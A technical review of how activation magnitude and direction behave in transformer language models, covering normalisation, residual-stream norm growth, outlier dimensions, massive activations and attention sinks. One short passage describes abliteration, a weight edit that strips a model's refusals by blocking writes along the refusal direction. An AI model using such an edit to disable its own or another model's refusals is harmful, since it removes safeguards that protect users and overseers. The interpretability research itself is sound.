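# Magnitude versus direction in reading and steering neural network representations

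## Magnitude, direction and what normalisation removes

A large language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and revises it many times before predicting the next word. A vector has a direction and a length, also called its magnitude or norm. Most methods for finding out what a model represents, or for changing what it does, treat a concept, such as French text or the refusal of a request, as a direction. Magnitude has been studied less, although it differs widely between layers, between models and between words in the same sentence, and many of these methods' calculations depend on it.

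### The vectors inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Meta's Llama models use and many other open models follow. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table then gives each token an embedding, a starting vector of d numbers, where d is 4,608 in Google's Gemma 2 27B. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block works on each position separately.

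Neither block replaces the vector that reaches it. It computes an output of the same size and adds it on:

h_new = h + F(Norm(h))

Here h is the activation, the vector that the model holds for one token at one point in the stack. F is the attention or feed-forward computation, and Norm is a rescaling step. In an attention block, F also uses the normalised vectors of other tokens. Because each block adds its output to the activation, the activation at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they often call a block's output a write to it. After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

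### Two quantities in one vector

The norm of an activation is its ordinary Euclidean length, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + h_d²). Dividing h by its norm leaves a vector of length one, ĥ, which holds the direction and nothing else. So any activation splits cleanly in two:

h = ‖h‖ · ĥ

The vector (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). The vector (30, 40) has the same direction and norm 50.

Almost every tool compares an activation with some reference vector w by means of the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The dot product mixes the two quantities:

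w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the vectors. The cosine alone, known as cosine similarity, runs from −1 to 1 and ignores both norms. Suppose w has length one and the dot product comes out at 6. The activation may have norm 10 and point fairly close to w (cosine 0.6, or 53 degrees), or it may have norm 60 and point almost at right angles to it (cosine 0.1, or 84 degrees). Nothing in the number 6 distinguishes the two cases.

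A token's nearest neighbours can change completely depending on the measure used. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, looked up the nearest neighbours of "apple" in a text encoder's embedding table. By cosine they got "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". By straight-line distance, which depends on length as well as direction, they got an invisible formatting character and junk tokens such as "altrin" and "heartnews". One word is weak evidence, but the example illustrates why people use direction to compare embeddings.

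Three kinds of tool are common in this field. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to detect a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations while it runs, for instance by adding a multiple of a chosen direction.

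All three rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the hypothesis that each feature of the input has its own direction W_i, and that when several features are present the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x_i is the strength of feature i. The paper supports this partly with empirical evidence, such as the old finding that the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". It also argues that because most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps, a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature has its own direction.

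In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) object that the hypothesis, as researchers usually formulate it, does not address magnitude. That is nearly right. The strengths x_i are magnitudes of a kind, but each belongs to a single feature, whereas ‖h‖ combines them all. For example, if two features have orthogonal directions of length one and strengths 3 and 4, the activation has norm 5 and its cosine with the first feature is 0.6. If the second strength grows to 40 and the first stays at 3, the norm rises to about 40.1 and the cosine with the first feature drops to 0.07, although that feature is as strong as before. The dot product with the first feature's direction is still 3. Cosine is therefore not automatically the safer measure, and the hypothesis does not settle which of the two a model's later computation depends on. Answering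 that requires looking at the normalisation step.

### The normalisation step

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make training faster and more stable. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + b

μ = (h₁ + … + h_d)/d, σ = √( ((h₁ − μ)² + … + (h_d − μ)²)/d )

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The gain g and the bias b are vectors that the model learns in training and then applies identically to every token.

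Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the subtraction of the mean contributed little, and dropped it:

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h/RMS(h), RMS(h) = √( (h₁² + … + h_d²)/d )

In their translation experiments, RMSNorm did about as well as LayerNorm, and it cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent across their models. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models all use it. Since RMS(h) is ‖h‖/√d, RMSNorm computes √d · ĥ and then applies the gain. The first step discards the norm and moves every activation to a sphere of radius √d. The gain then stretches some coordinates more than others, but by the same factors for every token, and Sun and colleagues point out that the next weight matrix can absorb those factors.

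The proof that a uniform rescaling disappears takes one line. For any c above 0, RMS(ch) = c · RMS(h), so

RMSNorm(ch) = g ⊙ ch/(c · RMS(h)) = g ⊙ h/RMS(h) = RMSNorm(h)

The same holds for LayerNorm, because multiplying h by c also multiplies μ and σ by c. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm also removes the component of h along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), because adding the same number to every coordinate changes μ but not h − μ.

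Most modern models are pre-norm, meaning that they normalise activations before each block, as in the update rule above. Multiplying an activation by 2 or by 200 therefore doesn't change the next block's input or output.

The identity fails for activations very close to zero, because software adds a tiny constant inside the square root to prevent division by zero. Such activations are rare in practice. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports that in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest root-mean-square input to the normalisation after attention is 0.012 in the first block and at least 0.14 in every later one. More importantly, the identity covers only uniform rescaling. If a single coordinate grows a thousandfold while the others stay the same, as happens with massive activations, the vector changes direction, and the other coordinates have much smaller normalised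 values than they would have had without that growth.

### Why a longer vector is harder to turn

Magnitude still matters in a pre-norm model, because the normalisation applies only to the copy of the activation that goes into the block. The residual stream keeps the original at full length, and the block adds its output to it.

If a block adds a write of length 5 at right angles to an activation of norm 10, the sum has norm √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 and points 26.6 degrees away from the original direction (tangent 5/10). Doubling the activation to norm 20 leaves the block's normalised input unchanged, so the write is the same, but it turns the activation by only 14.0 degrees (tangent 5/20). At norm 100, the turn would be 2.9 degrees. A write parallel to the activation lengthens it without turning it. The largest turn a write of length 5 can produce is 30 degrees at norm 10 and 14.5 degrees at norm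 20.

A little algebra makes this exact. By scale invariance,

ch + F(Norm(ch)) = c · ( h + F(Norm(h))/c )

and the factor c in front drops out at the next normalisation. The argument repeats block after block. Multiplying an activation by c therefore has the same effect on everything the model computes afterwards as leaving the activation alone and dividing every later write at that position by c. Magnitude acts as a weight on the past. A long activation preserves what it already holds, and a short one is open to revision. (The same dilution at the final normalisation is how entropy neurons adjust a model's confidence.)

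Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that during training a block can adapt the size of its writes to the typical norm at its depth, but not to the norm of each individual token, because normalisation has removed that information. The write is therefore too small for a token with an unusually large norm and too large for one with a small norm.

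Large embedding norms can cause visible errors in image generation. Textual Inversion teaches an image generator a new subject, such as a particular dog, by fitting one new token embedding to a few photographs. Kim, Park and colleagues found that the fitted embeddings often had norms above 20, while ordinary tokens in the text encoder have norms of about 0.4. When asked for a painting of the dog in a Santa hat, the generator might draw the dog without the hat. Their proof of why this happens uses S, the sum of the maximum output norms of the blocks. If the starting norm ‖x‖ exceeds S, the blocks together can turn the vector by at most (π/2) · S/(‖x‖ − S) radians, which shrinks towards zero as ‖x‖ grows.

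The inflated embeddings turned by an average of 21.3 degrees per block, compared with 33.5 degrees for embeddings that the same researchers fitted at an ordinary norm. I would not attribute that gap to length alone, because the two fitting procedures also produce embeddings with different directions.

The same researchers ran a cleaner test. This encoder adds a position vector to each embedding, and a small classifier could recover a token's position perfectly from the normalised sum. When they multiplied the norm of one embedding by factors of up to 16, the classifier's accuracy fell quickly once the norm passed the encoder's natural scale. The position vector was still in the sum, but it made up a smaller share of the normalised result.

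### How norms grow with depth

Repeated addition tends to make vectors longer. In the simplest case, which Figliolia and Millidge work through, a residual stream starts at norm 1 and receives orthogonal writes of length 1. Its norm after l writes is √(1 + l), which is only 7 after 48 writes. If the writes point partly in the stream's current direction, as they tend to early in training, growth is closer to linear.

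In trained models, the norm usually grows well beyond the square root. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a factor of five. They excluded the first token, whose norm follows a different curve. The growth seems to be built into the weights, because when they fed random vectors of a fixed size to the feed-forward blocks, the outputs from layers 30 to 43 still grew with depth at the same rate as the real outputs. They guess that the norm grows because normalisation removes the stream's scale from what each block receives. Without the scale, it is hard for a block to delete an old entry by writing its exact negative, and easier to outweigh the entry with larger writes. They were puzzled that in some models from the research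 group EleutherAI, the norm fell over part of the depth.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained their own models, so they could compare activations before and after training. In a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters, the variance of the activations rose roughly linearly with depth before training and exponentially after it. The steep growth therefore comes from training and not from addition alone.

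The growth in norm across layers varies by model. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that over five sampled layers the mean norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each of those layers, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times as large as in Llama. An absolute norm or steering vector length therefore means very little unless one knows the model and layer.

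How far a block turns the stream depends on the size of its write relative to the stream, so growth in the stream does not by itself make late blocks weaker. In GPT-2 XL the block outputs grew at about the same exponential rate as the stream (though attention seemed to fall off after about layer 30), so the ratio roughly held. Figliolia and Millidge think that in many models the writes grow too slowly to maintain the ratio, since larger writes need larger weights and standard training penalises those. They built an alternative that stores norm and direction separately and scales each write to the current norm. In ordinary models of 18 to 40 layers, the total turn over the whole stack grew less than in proportion to depth. In theirs it grew about linearly, and training loss was lower at all five depths they tried. Their design also removes the part of each write parallel to the stream and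 adds a learned control on write size, so the lower loss can't be attributed to the handling of the norm alone.

### Models that normalise block outputs

Gemma 2 departs from the plain pre-norm layout. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, applies RMSNorm to the input and also to the output of every attention and feed-forward block:

h_new = h + Norm(F(Norm(h)))

The inner normalisation works as before, so a uniform rescaling of h still has no effect on the block's output. The outer normalisation limits the size of the write, so an unusually large output inside the block can no longer reach the stream at full size. If all coordinates of the outer gain equal γ, every write has length γ√d, whatever the token. If the gains are unequal, the length varies somewhat, within limits that the gains set.

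Output normalisation does not keep the norm of the stream constant or guarantee small activations. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that in this layout the magnitude of the activations grows at most linearly with depth, whereas plain pre-norm models have no such bound. But the slope depends on the gains, which training can raise from one layer to the next. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found invalid entries in the residual stream of Gemma 2 27B at layer 31 of 46 when using float16, a number format that cannot hold anything above 65,504. The cause was probably overflow, though it may have happened inside a block and not in the stream itself. Hollowell therefore extracted the activations in bfloat16, which has a far wider range.

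The gains also interfere with edits to a model's weights. One way to remove a model's refusals is to alter its weight matrices so that no block can write along the refusal direction. In a model with output normalisation, the gain is applied after the altered matrix and scales coordinates unequally, so it can turn the output partly back towards that direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists four of its eight main models as affected in this way: Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1.

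The two OLMo models also differ from Gemma in where they normalise. Kim, Lee and colleagues class OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, but *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that OLMo 2 normalises only block outputs. If so, its blocks take in the raw residual stream, including its norm, and the invariance proof above does not apply to their inputs. It is worth checking where a model normalises before relying on that proof.

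### What a tool reads or changes

Probes, SAEs and steering methods differ in whether they read or change magnitude, direction or both. A linear probe on raw activations computes ‖h‖ cos θ, up to a constant, where θ is the angle between the activation h and the probe direction. A high score may therefore reflect a large norm as much as close alignment. If activations are first scaled to unit length, the score depends only on the angle. Adding a steering vector of fixed length changes both norm and direction, and how far it turns the activation depends on the activation's original norm. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen) argues for rotating activations at constant norm, because RMSNorm makes any earlier change effectively norm-preserving. This is true of the input to the next block, but the residual stream still carries the altered norm forward, which affects how far each later write turns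 it.

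## Finding outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

In most large language models, a few values in the residual stream are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. An average or principal component that includes them may reflect little else, so it helps to find them first. Three terms are easy to confuse here. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large at most tokens. A massive activation is a single enormous value at one coordinate of one token. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of other tokens' attention, regardless of the size of any value in the residual stream.

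### Outlier dimensions

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for outliers in a model's weights. BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, ends each layer with a LayerNorm, whose gain and bias largely determine how large each output coordinate is. They called a coordinate an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates out of 768, numbers 308 and 381. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, zeroing the gain and bias of two outlier coordinates throughout the model raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, compared with 2.00 when two random coordinates were zeroed.

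The rule needed looser cut-offs for two of their six BERT-type models, one of them RoBERTa. They also found that two public copies of BERT-base have outliers at different coordinates, so a list of coordinates applies only to the weights it was made from.

The same rule works on activations. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, averaged activations over each sentence and flagged coordinates more than three or five standard deviations from the mean. In the multilingual model XLM-R, coordinate 588 averaged −15.2 at layer 8. Outlier coordinates differed between layers and sometimes between languages. Averaging over a sentence shrinks the standard deviation, so the three-deviation rule flags more coordinates than it would on single tokens.

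Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, wanted to run models with 8-bit integers, but one very large value stretches the number range so far that small values round to zero. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6.0 in at least 25 per cent of layers and at least 6 per cent of token positions. They chose 6.0 because keeping everything above it in higher precision stopped the loss of quality. They set the other two thresholds so that exactly one coordinate qualified in their smallest model. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, an input of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. An absolute cut-off such as 6.0 is unreliable for the raw residual stream, because its scale can differ twentyfold between models. A multiple of the median or standard deviation is more reliable.

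### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. They describe this definition as loose, and some values fall close to the cutoff. In Llama 2 7B, the five largest magnitudes at one layer are 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, and the median is 0.2. The fifth is above 100 but only about 800 times the median, and they count at most four massive activations in this model. The gap is clearer in Llama 2 13B, where the two largest magnitudes are 1,264 and 781 and the third is 51.

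They also applied the LLM.int8() thresholds to both models and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions, none of which had massive activations. This is unsurprising, since two tokens in a sequence of 4,096 are 0.05 per cent of positions, far below the required 6 per cent. But coordinate 2100 of Llama 2 13B, which has massive activations, does count as an outlier under the weight-based definition, because its LayerNorm weight is an outlier. Anyone who reports an "outlier dimension" should therefore state the criterion they used.

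In 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues recorded the three largest values after every block, along with each block's own output, to show where these values enter and leave the stream. In Llama 2 7B, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately, block 4 of 64 adds them and block 62 cancels them. The affected coordinates always rise together and in nearly fixed proportions. The values above fit this pattern, since the ratio is nearly the same for the larger pair (2,622/1,547 = 1.69) and for the smaller pair at another token (802/477 = 1.68).

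Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, measure how concentrated a vector v is, using each coordinate's share of the squared norm:

p_i = v_i²/‖v‖²

R(v) = log d + p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d

R is 0 when all coordinates have the same magnitude and log d when only one is non-zero. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, so its maximum R is 8.3. A token with values of 2,557 and −1,507 in two coordinates and very little elsewhere scores about 7.7, whereas coordinates drawn at random from a bell curve score about 0.7. Rescaling v doesn't change R, so no absolute threshold is needed. This helps in models with less extreme values, such as Llama 3.2 1B, where the largest are around 400.

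### Attention sinks

An attention block contains several heads working in parallel. In each head, a token's attention weights on itself and the tokens before it sum to one. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted to run models on endless text while keeping only recent tokens in memory. When Llama 2 13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with newlines gave 5.60, so the model depended much more on their position than on their meaning.

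Xiao and colleagues identified sinks by looking at maps of attention. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned this into a number. For a text of T tokens, let A_i be the weight that token i gives to the first token in one head. The average is

α = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T)/T

The head has a sink if α exceeds 0.3, and the model's score is the percentage of its heads with a sink. In a 64-token text, α would be about 0.07 if every token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to pick the threshold. The score tends to fall as texts get longer, so they compare models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. On ordinary text, 92.5 per cent of heads in Llama 2 7B have a sink, compared with 99.0 per cent in Llama 3 8B and 77.0 per cent in GPT-2 XL.

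### Inspecting a model

The inspection requires recording the residual stream after every layer on a varied set of texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

A good first step is to plot the norm against layer on a logarithmic scale, separately for each token position. Averaging over positions hides a single large norm. If one token has norm 3,000 and the other 4,095 have norm 30, the mean is 30.7. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's norm jumps at layer 2, stays almost flat until layer 30 and then drops. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) plots the first token's norm in six models and finds that it grows by factors of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first few layers. In each model, the jump occurs at the same layer for every input. The plot should cover all layers, because Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop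 their large values in more than one step, and Llama 3 8B has them in nearly every layer. Some papers number layers from zero and others from one, which explains many apparent disagreements about where the jump occurs.

The next step is to list the largest individual values at each layer, with their coordinate, token and sign. In Llama 2 7B, these values fall at coordinates 1415 and 2533. Over 100 sequences, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of only 141 and 83. Comparing each coordinate's maximum and median magnitude across tokens then separates massive activations from outlier dimensions. A coordinate with a huge maximum and an ordinary median holds massive activations, and one with a large median is an outlier dimension.

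The third step is to compare the first token and delimiters, such as full stops and newlines, with everything else. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the affected tokens vary by model:

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens with massive activations | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline | 2,622 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264 |
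| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 |

The first token can develop massive activations even if it isn't a special start marker. When Mao and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B random vocabulary items without a start marker, the first item, "stejně", still developed them. Massive activations at other positions are harder to predict. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second such token from the middle of the network on, usually a digit in one corpus and an early content word in another. Fine-tuning can create more, so an inspection done beforehand may miss some. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to transcribe speech, and new sinks appeared at prompt tokens and at the markers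 around the audio and video. These sinks had massive activations in the same coordinates as the first token.

Many researchers discard the start of each text. For example, *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) leaves out the first 16 positions when computing statistics for Microsoft's Phi-2. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in Phi-2 at delimiters and at words with little meaning, and some of those may come later in the text. Excluding tokens by their norm, or by their values at the coordinates known to have massive activations, is safer than excluding them by position.

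The fourth measurement is the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which the activations vary most. Because variance depends on squared lengths, one token can dominate it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a lower bound on the top direction's share of the total squared length, before any mean is subtracted:

share ≥ (M + aR)/(M + R)

M is the first token's squared norm and R is the sum of the other tokens' squared norms. The number a runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. In the example above, M is 9 million and R is about 3.7 million, so the share is at least 71 per cent even if a is 0. With 1,000 tokens instead of 4,096, it would be at least 91 per cent. The share therefore depends on text length as well as on the model, so anyone reporting it should state the length.

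Recomputing the share without the first token shows whether that token is responsible. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this at the middle layer of several models. In Llama 3.1 8B the share fell from 97 to 3 per cent. In Qwen 2.5 7B it remained at 99.7 per cent, so dropping the first position would not fix the problem in that model.

The last step is to plot the attention that each token receives, layer by layer, next to the norms. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) did this for Llama 2 7B and found that the first token's norm and its share of attention both rise sharply around layer 2. The plot should cover every position, because from layer 3 on this model concentrates its attention on two tokens, the first one and the delimiter with massive activations. Each token's total should be divided by the number of tokens that can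 attend to it. Scores near the end of the text are unreliable because they average over few tokens, and the last token's score is only its attention to itself.

### Massive activations without a sink, and sinks without massive activations

The jumps in norm and attention coincide in ordinary text, but they can come apart. Gu and colleagues fed Llama 2 7B one token repeated 64 times, and the percentage of heads with a sink at the first position fell to zero. With random tokens it was 90.1. When all the tokens are the same, this model computes the same activation at every position, so all of them have massive activations and attention spreads out among them. The reverse also occurs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing where a model normalises, and the sinks remained. (How the large values form, and how they attract attention in standard models, is a separate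 question from how to detect them.)

### Outlier dimensions and token frequency

Massive activations have nearly the same value regardless of the text. Outlier dimensions vary more, partly with how common the token is. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and correlated the magnitudes at coordinates 308 and 381 with each token's frequency in data similar to BERT's training data. Both correlations were much higher than for random coordinates. The correlation for 381 was highest in the middle layers, where removing the coordinate also did the most damage. The correlation for 308 was strong in the early layers and faded later, but removing that coordinate hurt word prediction most in layers near the end.

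A correlation of this kind can't establish that frequency causes the outliers, despite the paper's title. The removal experiments do show that the model relies on them. Accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent without the two coordinates, and BERT began to predict common words too often. In one plotted example, removal also eliminated the columns in the attention maps that show many tokens attending to the same one, so outlier dimensions and sinks are probably connected in BERT.

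In models that predict the next word, removing outliers has the opposite effect on common words. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layer of eight such models on 50,000 passages. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median magnitude fell within the top 1 per cent of all magnitudes in the layer. The models had between 4 and 38 outliers, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers. The researchers found no massive activations in the last layer, as expected if late blocks cancel them.

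Pythia 12B has 36 of these coordinates. Zeroing them cut its accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Zeroing all the other coordinates instead made it predict only 195 different tokens and choose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The outliers appear to make the model favour common words by default, which the other coordinates can override. Five of the eight models behaved this way. OPT 13B and Gemma 9B lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy without their outliers, and StableLM 12B predicted fewer different tokens without them. A large value on most tokens therefore doesn't prove that a coordinate has this function.

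### Vision transformers and registers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Sun, Chen and colleagues examined three vision transformers. CLIP and DINOv2 had fewer than four massive activations per image, always at the same coordinates but at patches that varied between images. These activations appeared only in the later layers, unlike in language models. The third model, MAE, had no massive activations, but its coordinate 927 was large at every token, which makes it an outlier dimension.

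Darcet and colleagues had earlier noticed that some patches, mostly in the background, had unusually large norms. They proposed that the model was reusing these patches as working memory for information about the whole image. They trained new models with registers, which are extra learned tokens that belong to no patch, and the attention maps became smoother. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at one register but not at any patch. That register received most of the attention from the token used for classification.

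They doubt that registers hold information about the image. When they replaced every register's activation, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, ImageNet classification accuracy fell only from 86.3 to 86.2 per cent in the large model and stayed at 87.0 per cent in the largest. Classification depends on the whole image, so this is good evidence that registers mostly supply constants, although the model might also keep the same information elsewhere. Cleaning up the patches may not require retraining. Delisle and Tan describe work by Jiang and colleagues, who found the neurons that produce the high-norm patches and redirected their output to registers added to an already trained model.

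## How massive activations form and create attention sinks

Massive activations and attention sinks usually appear at the same tokens because massive activations tend to cause sinks. An early feed-forward block writes a few extreme values into the first token's activation. The residual stream carries them through most of the model, and normalisation makes that token's vector almost identical in every text. Attention heads can then learn to attend to this constant vector whenever they have little to add. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out most of this chain in Llama and Qwen models. Other researchers dispute parts of it, and some training choices produce a model with much of one and little of the other.

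### Writing, carrying and cancelling

In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 alternating attention and feed-forward blocks, block 14 writes the extreme values and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 writes them and block 62 cancels them. All of these are feed-forward blocks, which have even numbers. Between the writing and cancelling blocks, each block typically adds values 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already in the affected coordinates, so the extreme values barely change.

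A late block cancels the massive activations by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Exact deletion is normally hard for a block, but massive activations are probably easier to delete. Their values hardly vary between texts, so the block can learn to write the same opposing values each time.

### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

Llama and Qwen models use a type of feed-forward block called SwiGLU. Let x be the normalised activation that the block receives. Its norm is √d, if the weight matrices absorb the normalisation gain. The block computes

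F(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

W_gate and W_up each produce one number per hidden unit, and W_down maps the products of these numbers to a vector that is added to the residual stream. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative.

Suppose that SiLU(z) ≈ z. Hidden unit i then holds the product of two dot products, (g_i·x)(u_i·x), where g_i and u_i are the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up. Coordinate k of the output is a weighted sum of these products:

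F_k(x) ≈ w_k1 (g₁·x)(u₁·x) + w_k2 (g₂·x)(u₂·x) + … = xᵀ S_k x

The weights w_ki come from W_down, and S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the block's weights. For most coordinates, S_k has no exceptional eigenvalue. For the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the rest. If s is its eigenvector, scaled to length one, and θ is the angle between s and x, then

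F_k(x) ≈ λ (s·x)² = λ d cos²θ

The last step uses s·x = √d cos θ. (The corresponding line in the paper gives λ√d cos θ, which omits the square.) In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096, so an input with a cosine of 0.5 produces 1,024λ and an input with a cosine of 0.05 produces about 10λ. A tenfold difference in cosine therefore becomes a hundredfold difference in output. Since every input has the same norm, the block turns a difference in direction into a difference in magnitude.

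The affected coordinates rise together because they share nearly the same s. The ratios between their values are fixed because each is approximately a ratio of eigenvalues, and a coordinate with a negative massive activation has a negative λ. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large S_k matrices only at these coordinates, and only in the blocks that write or cancel the values. A few hidden units with very large entries in W_down and nearly parallel rows g_i and u_i produced these matrices. When those rows are parallel, the product of the two dot products is effectively a square.

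SwiGLU makes this amplification efficient but isn't necessary for it. The same researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with different feed-forward designs. The largest value was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with GeLU, an older design. It was still 688 when each feed-forward block was a single linear layer, and 637 when attention layers replaced the feed-forward blocks. In the last two models, the values built up over several layers.

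### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own normalised activation, whatever text follows. Training can shape this function so that it turns almost any first token towards s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary first, 31,887 of the 32,000 developed massive activations. The share was at least 98.4 per cent in all seven models tested. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had changed little during training.

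Full stops and newlines can develop massive activations, as a first token does. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the gain vector of the early normalisation, so their norms are unusually large after it. In several early heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves. The same mechanism explains the massive activations at every position of a text that repeats one token, since averaging identical value vectors gives the same result as each token attending only to itself.

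### What normalisation leaves of the token

Suppose one coordinate of a token's vector is 1,000 and the other coordinates together have norm 20. With d = 4,096, RMSNorm rescales the whole vector to norm 64, which leaves the other coordinates with norm 64 × 20/1,000.2 ≈ 1.28. Without the large value, their norm would be 64, about fifty times larger.

Most of what distinguishes a token with a massive activation is in its other coordinates. If two tokens share a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, and their remaining coordinates form perpendicular vectors of norm 20, their cosine similarity is 1,000²/(1,000² + 20²) ≈ 0.9996. Without the shared value, it would be 0. In Llama 2 7B, tokens with massive activations differ before block 4, but their cosine similarities to each other are close to 1 after it. Later blocks therefore receive nearly the same input from these tokens in any text, as if that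 input were a set of learned parameters.

Making the massive activation larger adds little. At 10,000, the cosine in the example would be 0.999996, which makes almost no difference to the next block. A result from Sun, Canziani and colleagues is consistent with this. When they trained a model without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0 to 33.8 per cent.

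### How a constant vector attracts attention

In each attention head, a token produces a query, and every token it can attend to has a key and a value. The attention scores are the scaled dot products of the query with these keys. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values.

A key is a linear function of the normalised activation. A token with massive activations therefore has nearly the same key in every text, and this key lies in a space of one or two dimensions. A head can learn queries that reliably have a large dot product with this key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, ordinary queries lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In other heads they don't, so a massive activation makes a sink possible but doesn't produce one in every head.

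Suppose a token can see 100 tokens and the first one's score is 7 higher than the others, which are all equal. The first token's weight is e⁷/(e⁷ + 99) ≈ 0.92, which leaves 0.08 for the other 99 tokens together. If the first token has a value vector close to zero, the head's output is about 8 per cent of what the other tokens would have produced on their own, so the head is almost switched off. A head can't give zero weight to every token under softmax, so a token with a tiny value vector is a useful place to put the excess weight. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe sinks in the middle layers this way and found that how much a head uses its sink varies with the text.

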